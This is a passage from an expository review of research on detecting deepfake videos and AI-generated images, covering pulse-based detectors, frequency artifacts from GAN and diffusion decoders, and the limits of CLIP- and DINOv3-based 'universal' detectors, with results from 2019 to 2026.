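| Face | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.694 |
| Background | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.537 |
| Face, frames shuffled | 0.521 | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Face, 0.7–4 Hz only | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Face, 4–12 Hz only | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.637 |

Face reenactment makes a still picture follow the movements in another video. The reenactment methods in this test, like talking-face software, generate the whole frame, and for both types the background was as useful as the face. The background was much less useful for face swaps and the FaceForensics++ fakes, which keep genuine footage around the face.

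Shuffling the frames removed the signal, so it came from changes over time and not from unusual colors. Most of the information was at frequencies above the range of human heart rates. When Harraq and Aldwairi gave real and fake talking-face videos the same resolution, frame rate and encoding, the AUC was still 0.986, so the signal was not simply a difference in file format.

They then changed the color signals directly, without retraining the detectors, to see which changes would make a fake look real or a real video look fake. Before any changes, the detectors misclassified 2.0% of each group.

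| Change to the talking-face test | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| Add an artificial pulse to fakes | 2.5% of fakes |
| Remove 0.7–4 Hz from real videos | 3.7% of real videos |
| Remove everything above 8 Hz from fakes | 97% of fakes |
| Raise 12–12.5 Hz in real videos to the level in fakes | 99.8% of real videos |

A video with 25 frames a second can't contain frequencies above 12.5 Hz, and a signal at that limit alternates from one frame to the next. The detectors were therefore relying mainly on a very fast flicker in color. Removing a range of higher frequencies from real videos made the detectors misclassify 9.0% or 15.7% of them, depending on the range. Removing the pulse range, which was equally wide, had less effect.

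RhythmFormer was an exception. Removing the heart-rate frequencies made it misclassify 13.7% of real videos, compared with 5.1% and 1.4% when the other ranges were removed. It responded to something in the pulse range, but it was the weakest of the four detectors on talking faces.

### Where the flicker comes from

Harraq and Aldwairi tested whether the generators caused the flicker by using two of them to recreate 199 real videos, with the same person making the same movements. CHROM could distinguish the recreations from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931 when a generator animated the face from the first frame alone. The AUC was 0.582, close to guessing, when one of the generators rebuilt every frame from the corresponding original frame.

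A likely explanation, which Harraq and Aldwairi offer only as a hypothesis, is that animation software makes small color errors in each frame, and nothing forces the errors in one frame to match those in the next. The flicker was much stronger in the talking-face collection than in their recreated videos, so some of it may come from how the generators save their output.

If this explanation is right, a generator that keeps colors steadier would defeat the detector without imitating a heartbeat. The results on older face swaps are consistent with this. The original Celeb-DF fakes came from software designed to reduce flicker, and CHROM reached an AUC of only 0.604 on them, compared with about 0.95 or higher on most of the other face-swap methods.

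### Real videos from another collection

The detectors had also learned to recognize where videos came from. After training on the real videos and talking-face fakes in Celeb-DF++, the CHROM detector labeled 99.1% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, or 99.7% when trained on all 22 types of fakes. The detector trained on talking faces flagged only 1% of another set of real videos, collected from YouTube in the same way as the Celeb-DF++ videos.

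Harraq and Aldwairi trained a classifier to distinguish the real videos in Celeb-DF++ from the real videos in FaceForensics++, and it reached an AUC of 1.000. A detector that relies on such differences between datasets may flag genuine footage as fake when it comes from an unfamiliar camera or website. The problem also affects detectors that don't use pulse. One built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, flagged 86% to 88% of the real FaceForensics++ videos as fake.

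Using the same videos for training and testing can hide this kind of weakness. One detector that combined pulse signals with lip measurements had an AUC of 0.929 when the same real videos appeared in both sets, but only 0.634 when it was tested on new people.

The malware classifiers that treated short sandbox records as suspicious similarly relied on a cue from the test conditions. With pulse detectors, the mistake was harder to notice because high accuracy seemed to confirm the biological explanation. Harraq and Aldwairi recommend that developers of such detectors also report results for the background, shuffled frames and frequencies outside the heart-rate range.

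The study had only about 100 real test videos, from nine celebrities, and its experiment with recreated videos had 32 to 34 test clips of each kind. The researchers also built their own classifiers instead of testing FakeCatcher. The one published pulse detector they could run, DeepFakesON-Phys, reached an AUC of only 0.575 on talking faces. The results show that these detectors did not mainly depend on the absence of a pulse, but they do not show that every fake has one.

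### The case for local blood flow

There is still evidence that making a deepfake distorts the pulse signal in a video. Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, made 1,188 fakes from videos of people whose pulse had been recorded with a sensor, so they could compare the pulse in each fake with the sensor reading from the original recording. The average error in heart rate was 3.1 beats a minute for real videos, 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer, which animates a person with movements from another video.

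A detector using only features from a pulse-extraction network had an AUC of 0.89 on the face swaps and 0.95 on motion transfer. Adding head pose, gaze and facial movements raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.97. But Yang and colleagues did not report tests on the background or with shuffled frames, so flicker may have helped the detector. The heart-rate errors are stronger evidence of damage to the pulse, but nobody can calculate them for an online video unless there is a sensor reading from the person in it.

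Seibold and colleagues propose measuring how blood flow varies across the face instead of averaging over all the skin. The pulse reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times and with different strengths, so a face swap might inherit a realistic overall heart rate but still have an unrealistic pattern of blood flow. In a preliminary experiment on some of their own videos, a neural network given maps of these local signals reached an AUC of 0.874.

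The pattern of blood flow across a face would be harder to fake than a single heart rate, because the forger would have to reproduce many small color changes in the right places and at the right times. But measuring the pattern requires better video, since compression can remove these changes from genuine faces too. Seibold and colleagues expect that attackers may try to imitate blood flow patterns, and they cite generators that already add or alter a pulse.

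It is also unclear whether the network used blood flow. The maps could contain flaws from blending the new face into the video, and the network could have learned to recognize those. One way to check would be to remove the heart-rate frequencies before making the maps. If the network could still identify the fakes, it would be relying on something else.

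## Frequency artifacts in generated images, 2019–2026

Generated images can contain patterns across their width and height, similar to the color flicker over time in some deepfake videos. Generators leave these patterns when they enlarge a small internal image into a large one. Around 2020, several research groups built very accurate detectors that relied on the patterns, and some thought the flaw was inherent in this kind of generator. In 2021, another group changed a single step in the generators, and one of these detectors then missed nearly every fake. Newer generators also leave traces, but researchers disagree about which traces will last.

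### What a frequency spectrum shows

A row of pixels can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and account for smooth areas such as a clear sky. High-frequency waves change within a few pixels and account for edges, hair and other fine detail. The highest-frequency wave an image can contain alternates from one pixel to the next. The frequency spectrum shows how strong each wave is.

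The spectrum of a whole image is a two-dimensional map, because the waves can run in any direction. Researchers often average over all directions to get a single curve from the lowest frequency to the highest.

Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so low frequencies dominate. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which the power at frequency f (the amplitude squared) was roughly proportional to 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. A generated image can depart from this pattern and still look convincing, because errors in the finest detail are hard to see.

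### How enlarging an image repeats its spectrum

A generator usually enlarges its small internal image in several steps, doubling the width and height each time. One common method, transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a filter. The filter replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using weights the generator learned during training.

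Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, proved that inserting zeros repeats the spectrum. The smallest example is a row of two pixels, a and b:

1. The spectrum of (a, b) is (a + b, a − b). The first entry measures overall brightness, and the second measures how much the pixels alternate.
2. Inserting a zero after each value gives (a, 0, b, 0).
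3. A row of four values has a spectrum with four entries. Each entry is a weighted sum of the values, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −i, −1, i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1.
4. The second and fourth values are zero, so their weights make no difference. The spectrum is (a + b, a − b, a + b, a − b), which is the original spectrum twice.

If a is 5 and b is 3, the spectrum changes from (8, 2) to (8, 2, 8, 2). The third entry is the highest frequency, where a photograph normally has very little, but here it is as strong as the first entry, which is the overall brightness.

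The filter has to remove the unwanted copy. Nearest-neighbor interpolation, a simple method, fills each gap with the value next to it. This gives (5, 5, 3, 3), and the third entry of the spectrum becomes 5 − 5 + 3 − 3 = 0. But a learned filter may leave part of the copy, since training does not force it to remove high frequencies. After two doublings, the remainder can appear as bright spots a quarter and three quarters of the way across the spectrum. A filter that removes too much blurs the image, which is also a sign that the image was generated.

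Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) add in *Watch your Up-Convolution* that the commonly used 3×3 filters are too small to correct such a wide range of frequencies. They found that transposed convolution added too much high-frequency content, while interpolation left too little.

### Detectors based on the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the spectrum instead of the pixels and tested them on images from CycleGAN, a generator that can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. After training on real and generated horses, a classifier that used pixels averaged 81.2% accuracy over 14 kinds of image, and one that used the spectrum averaged 92.9%.

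They also trained the classifier without CycleGAN's images. Their program, AutoGAN, passed real photographs through a generator with a similar structure that had learned to reproduce its input. The classifier then used these copies as examples of fakes. With horse photographs, this worked slightly better than training on CycleGAN's images, at 94.0%, but with winter landscapes it reached only 72.4%. The method also requires knowing roughly how the forger's generator works.

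Frank and colleagues found grid-like patterns in the spectra of images from every GAN they examined. They trained one of these GANs, StyleGAN, with three methods of enlarging images. Methods that smoothed the enlarged image more left a weaker pattern. They called the cause a "structural and fundamental problem" in how GANs make images.

Durall and colleagues used the averaged curve and reported up to 100% accuracy on public collections of fake faces. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) used only two numbers to describe the highest-frequency quarter of the curve: its height and how steeply it fell. They classified each image by comparing it with the five most similar labeled examples.

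In real photographs of faces, wave strength in this range at first fell roughly in proportion to 1/f⁴. In images from four of the five generators tested, it fell more slowly than 1/f. From three quarters of the maximum frequency to the maximum, a 1/f⁴ decline would reduce the strength by about 68%, and a 1/f decline would reduce it by 25%.

This simple classifier was 99.2% accurate on large uncompressed images. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, reduced its accuracy to 94.4% at a high quality setting (95) and 83.9% at a medium one (85).

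Dzanic and colleagues called the difference a "systematic shortcoming" of generated images, and Durall and colleagues described it as "independent of the underlying architecture", but both groups also showed how to remove it. Durall and colleagues penalized a GAN during training when the spectrum of its images differed from the average for real photographs, and Dzanic and colleagues proposed editing the spectrum of finished images. A forger who knew about the difference could therefore hide it. It was less clear whether it might also disappear from generators that weren't designed to hide it.

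### Changing only the last step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) looked for such a generator in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned that a small grid cannot contain the highest frequencies of a large image, so a generator's early steps, which work on small grids, were probably not directly responsible for errors in those frequencies. They therefore changed only the last enlargement step.

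One experiment used three GANs with the same network but different training objectives, all trained on 128-pixel-wide photographs of celebrities. The last upsampling step filled the gaps between values with zeros, copies of the nearest value, or averages of the neighboring values (bilinear interpolation). Combining each method with four arrangements of the learned filters that follow produced 36 variants, in addition to the three original GANs.

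Every GAN that inserted zeros in its last upsampling step produced images with excess high frequencies. Of the 24 variants that used copies or averages instead, 22 avoided the excess, and their image quality was comparable to that of the originals. The training objective and the rest of the network were unchanged.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues then trained Dzanic's detector on real photographs and images from each original GAN, and tested it on the variants. These are the shares of fakes it caught when a single filter, five by five values in size, followed the last enlargement:

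| Filling the gaps with | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 84.8% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Copies | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Averages | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Recall stayed below 0.5% for all 24 variants that used copies or averages, including the two whose spectra still looked wrong. Giving the detector five times as many training images did not help.

The result was the same for pictures of bedrooms. For StarGAN, which alters existing photographs of faces, only averages removed the excess; with copies, it remained and the detector still caught about half of the fakes. Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not claim that their change works for every generator, and they judged the match between spectra by eye because no accepted measure existed. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim they were testing, that these generators could not reproduce the high frequencies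 of real images.

The cue therefore came from a design choice, the use of zeros in the last enlargement, rather than from image synthesis in general. The detector had learned how particular GANs were built, which made it similar to a malware signature. The mathematics behind it was correct but less general than it had seemed, because it described only one way of enlarging an image and generators could use another.

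A detector trained on the new images might have found something else, so the experiment does not show that they were undetectable. The averaged curve can also hide narrow peaks. Frank and colleagues found grid patterns in images from ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, which already used interpolation.

Their developers had followed a general move away from transposed convolution, which can leave a visible checkerboard in the picture. This was drift, because the aim was better image quality. Other researchers worked on the spectrum directly. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) describes a GAN with a discriminator that compares spectra, and reports that the GAN's averaged spectral curves fit those of real images almost perfectly at a width of 64 pixels. Chandrasegaran and colleagues noticed that the published code for Durall's penalty also filled the gaps in the last upsampling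 step with copied pixels, which was enough to correct the spectrum even without the penalty.

### Weaker peaks in diffusion models

Some diffusion models remove noise directly from the pixels. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work on a much smaller grid. They use an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into the grid and whose decoder rebuilds the full image from it. Because the decoder has to enlarge the grid, it can leave the same kinds of traces as a GAN.

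In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found peaks in the spectra of latent diffusion images, whose positions depended on the decoder. Decoders that enlarged the grid by a factor of four produced peaks at multiples of a quarter of the sampling frequency (one cycle per pixel), while those that enlarged it by eight produced peaks at multiples of an eighth. Some recent generators produced weaker peaks, but comparing pixels at fixed distances from each other usually still revealed regular patterns.

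One pattern came from the training data rather than the network. Corvi and colleagues examined diffusion models trained on JPEG-compressed photographs of bedrooms. JPEG processes an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels, which leaves a faint grid, and the models reproduced that grid. Real compressed photographs contain it too, so a detector that treats the grid as a sign of synthesis could misclassify them.

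GAN detectors did much worse on images from diffusion models. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) tested existing detectors on five GANs and five diffusion models. The best detector's average AUC fell from 1.00 on the GANs to 0.914 on the diffusion models. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall fell from 99.7% to 25.7%.

A detector trained on GAN images did not work on diffusion images, but retraining solved this problem almost completely. A detector trained on diffusion images also worked on GAN images. Ricker and colleagues suggest that diffusion images contain fewer artifacts, partly because many lack the grid pattern.

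GANs with transposed convolution produced too much high-frequency content, but Ricker and colleagues found that diffusion models tended to produce too little. They attribute this to a training objective that favors how an image looks over exact fine detail. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) also reports a shortage, which varied between models and shrank when the model used more denoising steps. A user can therefore weaken this cue by choosing a slower, higher-quality setting.

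### Do detectors still use the peaks?

In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) still found spectral peaks in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. To test whether detectors depended on the peaks, they erased them from the images and ran the detectors again. They compared five neural-network detectors with a simple one that measured only the strength of the peaks.

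The simple detector caught 75% of the original fakes, at a threshold that had flagged 5% of a separate set of real photographs. Erasing peaks spaced at multiples of a sixteenth reduced its recall by an average of 97%. One neural network lost 51% of its recall and another lost 26%, but the other three lost 9% or less. Most of the networks must therefore have been using something other than these peaks. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that detectors built on general-purpose image models, for instance, rely mainly on lower frequencies.

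The spectrum alone has also become less reliable for identifying generated images. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained classifiers on the spectra of real photographs and images from five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL·E 3. Their best classifier was 85.5% accurate, even though it had trained on images from the same generators. This figure is not directly comparable with the 99.2% that Dzanic and colleagues reported, because Roy and Minu first shrank every image to 224 pixels. Shrinking removes the finest detail, so their result is only weak evidence about the highest frequencies in the original files.

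### An upturn at the end of the spectrum

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that one cue does recur across generators. In real photographs, the averaged curve falls all the way to the highest frequency. In generated images, they found that it turns upward just before the end, even when the image has too little high-frequency content overall. They measure the upturn as follows, using logarithms to base 10:

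upturn = log(power at the highest frequency) − log(lowest power in the last part of the curve)

The upturn is 0.30 if the power at the end of the curve is twice the minimum, and zero if the curve never rises. Li and colleagues found an upturn in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece. They also found one in real photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder.

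Their explanation concerns activation functions, simple operations that a neural network applies to each value between its filters. A filter can strengthen or weaken a wave but cannot create a new frequency. An activation function can. For example, squaring a wave doubles its frequency:

cos²(kt) = 1/2 + 1/2 cos(2kt)

Repeating this over many layers could push energy toward the end of the spectrum. The upturn almost vanished when Li and colleagues removed the activation functions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and it became much weaker when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. They expect the upturn to recur because nearly all current generators are trained networks with activation functions. They distinguish it from the excess that Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed, because they found the upturn in generators that do not insert zeros in the last step.

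Li and colleagues also used the upturn to guide the training of a detector that takes only ordinary pixels as input. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on generated images) rose from 94.2% to 97.0%, averaged over nine test collections. When they used an equally wide frequency range that left out the end of the spectrum, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

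The case for a universal cause is weaker. Removing activation functions from a network trained with them disrupts everything it does, so the upturn may have vanished for other reasons. The proof also leaves out the enlargement steps and treats the signal as continuous. In a digital image, frequencies above the maximum that the pixel grid can represent fold back into lower ones, so new frequencies don't necessarily collect at the end of the curve. The curve for the real faces that Dzanic and colleagues studied leveled off near the end, which is close to an upturn.

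### Traces of the decoder

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, asked whether detectors respond to synthetic content at all. They studied inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a photograph, such as a single object. Latent diffusion models pass the whole photograph through the autoencoder, so the decoder slightly changes even the unedited parts.

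The researchers made 30,000 such edits, then restored the original pixels outside the edited area. The synthetic content was unchanged, but most detectors now failed to detect it. Among commercial services, Hive Moderation's recall fell from 83% to 10% and Sightengine's from 86% to 12%. B-Free, designed to avoid misleading cues, held up best of the methods tested, but its accuracy was only 56% when the edit covered a fifth of the image or less.

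To find the cause, Nebioglu and colleagues varied the content and the background separately. These are the results for a detector that Corvi and colleagues had developed:

| Image | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Synthetic edit, background from the decoder | 89% |
| Real content put back, background from the decoder | 88% |
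| Synthetic edit, original background | 11% |
| Synthetic edit by a model that works directly on pixels | 10% |

The detector was responding to traces left by the decoder and hardly at all to the edit. In a separate measurement that supports this, passing a photograph through the autoencoder accounted for 97% of the change in the background's spectrum.

Forgers can exploit the weakness without special knowledge, because Photoshop and other common programs can already preserve the original background. Training on the pasted images helped, but the best detector trained this way reached only 75% accuracy. However, most edits in the study were small, with a median of about 4% of the image, so there was little synthetic content to find. The results do not show that detectors fail on fully synthetic images, where the decoder has produced every pixel.

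Many image generators use similar decoders, but a test for the trace of one decoder can miss most images made with a nearly identical one. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) passed images through an autoencoder and measured how much they changed. An image that has already come out of the same autoencoder changes very little, while a real photograph changes more. At a 5% false positive rate, this test caught 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when Pandey used each version's own decoder, but only 7% to 42% with nearly identical versions of the decoders.

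A detector trained on real photographs and their autoencoder copies worked on a wider range of generators. It caught an average of 87.5% of the fakes from eight generators, not all of them latent diffusion models, and did about as well as a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. But resizing and recompressing an image once, or blurring it slightly, lowered the recall of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. Images on social media usually go through at least some of this processing.

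### Testing whether a trace will last

The findings about the upturn and the decoder are compatible. Li and colleagues found the upturn in autoencoder copies of real photographs, so it may be one of the decoder traces that detectors respond to. The disagreement is over whether the trace comes from something all generators share or from the decoders that happen to be popular.

To help settle whether the upturn results from another design choice, researchers could repeat the 2021 experiment, training generators that differ only in activation function, decoder or upsampling method and measuring the upturn in each. Training each network from scratch would avoid the problem of disabling parts of a finished one. If the upturn disappeared in some of them while the images stayed equally good, a design choice would be responsible.

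Researchers should also try to remove the upturn on purpose, which they could do by applying a penalty like the one Durall and colleagues used to the last tenth of the curve. If determined attempts failed, or succeeded only by making the images visibly worse, the upturn would be much more likely to last. Without such attempts, its presence in every current generator may only mean that no developer has had a reason to remove it. Every GAN that Durall and colleagues plotted in 2020 also had the excess of high frequencies.

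A third test is to fix the measurement and threshold now, then apply them to generators built later. These should include models that work directly on pixels, since their images should lack any trace that depends on the autoencoder.

Even a trace that passed all these tests might not identify fakes. If trained neural networks in general leave the trace, it could also appear in a genuine photograph after a phone or photo editor used such a network to remove noise or enlarge the picture. Researchers would need to measure the false positive rate on photographs processed this way. The detector that flagged 1% of untouched photographs flagged 91% of them after an autoencoder processed them without adding anything to the scene.

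## The search for a detector that works on any generator, 2019–2026

Detectors that look for a known frequency pattern fail when generators stop producing it. From 2019, some researchers instead trained neural networks on examples, hoping the networks would learn to recognize a trace that all generators shared, even if nobody could describe it. Such a "universal" detector would also work on generators that did not exist yet. Several of these detectors did well on the generators of their time but little better than guessing on later ones. There is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do, but it does not explain the failures so far.

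### Training on one generator

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on the output of a single GAN, ProGAN. They used 20 versions of ProGAN, each generating one kind of object or scene, to make about 360,000 fakes, and added as many real photographs. They then tested the classifier on ProGAN and ten other generators, including several GANs, a program that enlarges photographs and a face-swapping program.

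Their main measure was average precision, which, like AUC, measures how well the scores rank fake images above real ones. When half of the test images are fake, guessing gives about 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The classifier reached 96% on StyleGAN but only 67% on GauGAN, which turns rough layouts into realistic scenes.

Randomly blurring and compressing the training images raised the GauGAN figure to 98%, even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. But it lowered the figure for the enlarging program from 94% to 64%. That program's output differs from real photographs only in fine detail, which blurring removes. The average over all eleven generators hardly changed.

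StyleGAN2 came out after Wang and colleagues had written their paper, and one version of their classifier reached 99.1% on it without further training. They took this as evidence that a detector could work on future generators, "given that they use similar underlying building blocks". All eleven generators in the main test met this condition, since each built images by alternating learned filters with enlargement steps. On faces altered in Photoshop, the classifier did no better than chance.

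Wang and colleagues warned that the situation might not last. They also pointed out that a forger usually needs only one image, and can generate many and pick one the detector misses.

### Good rankings but low recall

In *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?*, Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) trained seven detectors, including the one designed by Wang and colleagues, on the same ProGAN images and tested them on about 39,000 other GAN images. Several had an AUC above 0.9 on small images, but recall was much lower at the false positive rates that large-scale screening requires. At a 5% false positive rate, Wang's design caught 69% of the small images from StyleGAN2 and 45% of those from BigGAN.

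The different measure only partly explains the contrast with the earlier 99.1%, because a detector that ranks images that well would normally catch more than 90% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate. The choice of real images may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues compared each generator's fakes with real images from that generator's training data, while Gragnaniello and colleagues used a common pool of photographs from other sources.

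Wang's network shrinks its internal copy of the image in the first layer, which discards fine detail. When Gragnaniello and colleagues removed this step, recall on BigGAN rose from 45% to 92%. But they concluded that the field was "still very far from having reliable tools", partly because halving an image's width and height had "catastrophic effects" on detection.

### Unfamiliar images count as real

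The new detectors had so far faced mostly GANs. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested Wang's detector on diffusion models and on an autoregressive generator, a small open-source version of DALL·E:

| Generator | Real images labeled real | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
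| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| Small DALL·E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector erred consistently, labeling nearly everything outside the GAN family as real. Ojha and colleagues argue that learning one pattern shared by the fakes is easier than learning all the ways a photograph can look real. The network therefore learned to recognize GAN traces, and "real" became what they call a "sink class" for everything else.

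A better threshold helped, but not enough. When Ojha and colleagues chose the best possible threshold for each generator, average accuracy rose from 65% to 76%, but accuracy on latent diffusion was still only about 63%. A real user could choose thresholds this way only with labeled fakes from each generator.

### Features from a general vision model

Ojha and colleagues' solution was to use a network that nobody had trained to detect fakes. CLIP, developed by OpenAI, learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It summarizes an image as a list of numbers, called features, and the version they used produced 768 of them. They left CLIP unchanged and tried two simple ways of classifying its features, using only ProGAN images and real photographs as examples:

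- Nearest neighbor: find the example whose features are most similar to those of the new image, and give the new image the same label.
- Linear classifier: multiply each feature by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

On diffusion models and the small DALL·E, the two methods averaged 82% to 84% accuracy, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of Wang's detector. When trained on latent diffusion images instead, a linear classifier using the same features reached an average precision of 97% on GANs, compared with 60% for a conventional network trained on those images.

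The method depended on leaving CLIP unchanged. When Ojha and colleagues retrained the whole network on ProGAN images, its average accuracy over all the generators was 61%, slightly worse than Wang's detector. Retraining allowed the network to learn new features for detecting ProGAN's traces, while the linear classifier could only reweight existing features. The choice of vision model also mattered, because features from networks trained on a smaller collection of labeled photographs worked much less well.

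Accuracy still varied widely. The linear classifier was 94% accurate on latent diffusion with its standard settings, 70% on guided diffusion and 67% on face swaps.

### Why the features transfer

Researchers have often described the cues in such features as "semantic", meaning that they concern what the picture shows, such as a hand with six fingers. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva tested this idea by making synthetic copies of real photographs. A foundation model is a large network, like CLIP, that people can use for many tasks. Their procedure had three steps:

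1. Run a diffusion model's steps in reverse on a real photograph, which gradually turns it into noise, and stop partway.
2. Run the model forward from that point to remove the noise. Stopping early in the first step produces a nearly identical copy of the photograph.
3. Repeat this with different stopping points and give all the copies to the detector.

They did this with 1,000 photographs and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The detector's scores rose sharply at stopping points where the copies still showed the same scene in almost the same way, so the detector must have been responding mainly to something other than the content.

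The researchers then combined the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa. The detectors' decisions depended mostly on which image supplied the low frequencies. Restoring only the very lowest frequencies of the real photograph moved the decision toward "real". So the useful traces were mainly in the low and middle frequencies, not in the fine detail where earlier detectors had looked for spectral peaks.

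This helps explain why such detectors still work well after resizing and compression, which mostly affect fine detail. It also makes them less sensitive to autoencoders. Passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder raised one detector's false positive rate only from 2.1% to 4.5%. The older detector from the previous section flagged 91% of such copies.

The copies also varied less than the originals. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this with "effective dimensionality", roughly the number of independent ways the images' internal representations vary. If two kinds of variation are equally large, the number is 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total, it is about 1.4. The number fell as the diffusion model regenerated more of the image, which suggests that the model reproduces only part of the variety in real photographs.

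If diffusion models in general share this shortage, a detector trained on one of them should work on others. The researchers trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv3, a newer vision model, using fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone. Its average AUC over ten generators was 0.988, compared with 0.849 when they used features from an open version of CLIP. One of the ten, PixelDiT, which came out in November 2025, works directly on pixels, so the result does not depend on the trace of an autoencoder.

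The explanation is still incomplete. The experiments with copies covered only two closely related generators, and the frequency test left out copies the detectors had missed. Nobody has worked out how diffusion produces the low-frequency traces. The tests also measured drift rather than adaptation, since none of the generators had been trained to avoid these detectors.

### Near chance on newer generators

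Later detectors became steadily more accurate on the collection of generators that Ojha and colleagues had assembled. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.8% for C2P-CLIP, a detector that adapts CLIP, and 97.3% for its own method, both trained only on ProGAN images.

Newer generators gave a very different picture. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared published detectors on nine GANs and nine diffusion models. The table gives balanced accuracy, so 50% is chance. UnivFD is Ojha's linear classifier, and the last two rows are newer detectors built on DINOv3:

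| Detector | GAN average | Midjourney v6 | DALL·E 3 | FLUX | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 88.1% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| FatFormer | 96.7% | 47.6% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 46.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 92.7% | 60.6% | 50.4% | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| SAFE | 93.8% | 76.1% | 41.9% | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| DDA | 91.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| ACEF | 95.1% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

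UnivFD, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP all use CLIP, and their accuracy on the newest generators was mostly close to chance. Li and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, so it is unclear from these results whether the detectors' scores no longer separated generated images from real ones or the detectors only needed a new threshold.

CLIP's features were probably still useful. In Cozzolino's tests, a linear classifier on the open version of CLIP, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an AUC of 0.847 on Flux. The models and measures differ, but part of the problem is likely that UnivFD took its examples of fakes from ProGAN.

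SAFE's high scores on FLUX and Imagen 3 should also be read with caution. SAFE looks for traces in fine detail, and its accuracy was only 50.3% on GenImage, another image collection, after Li and colleagues lightly compressed the fakes. Real and fake images in such collections often come in different file formats. A detector can learn that difference, and compressing the fakes removes much of it.

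Detectors trained on altered faces do even worse on fully synthetic images. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, tested eight of them on images from twelve text-to-image generators, and their average AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. The best was GenD, which Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. They made it by adjusting only 0.03% of the parameters in a general vision model, and trained it only on face manipulations from FaceForensics++. GenD transferred well to other face-manipulation datasets, with an AUC of 0.96 on one set of celebrity face swaps, but its training data included no fully synthetic images.

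### Covering more kinds of artifact

The two detectors that held up best in Li's comparison learn from altered copies of real photographs. DDA passes each photograph through an autoencoder and treats the copy as a fake. The original and the copy have the same content, size and format, so the detector cannot use any of these to tell them apart.

Li and colleagues' ACEF adds a second kind of copy. It shrinks each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarges it with a GAN built for upscaling. Training on the autoencoder copies worked better for detecting images from diffusion models, while the GAN copies worked better for images from GANs. Mixing the two kinds did not reliably combine their strengths, so Li and colleagues trained a separate detector on each kind and then a third component to combine the detectors. With the same version of DINOv3, the separate detectors averaged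 91.0% and 88.3% accuracy over all 18 generators, and the combination averaged 94.6%.

Much of the improvement over older detectors came from the vision model. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 raised DDA's average from 81.3% to 90.9% without changing its training method.

ACEF's success therefore gives only limited support to the original hope that all generators share a single trace. ACEF covers two known ways of producing artifacts, and covering both worked better than relying on either. A generator that leaves a third kind of artifact could still evade it.

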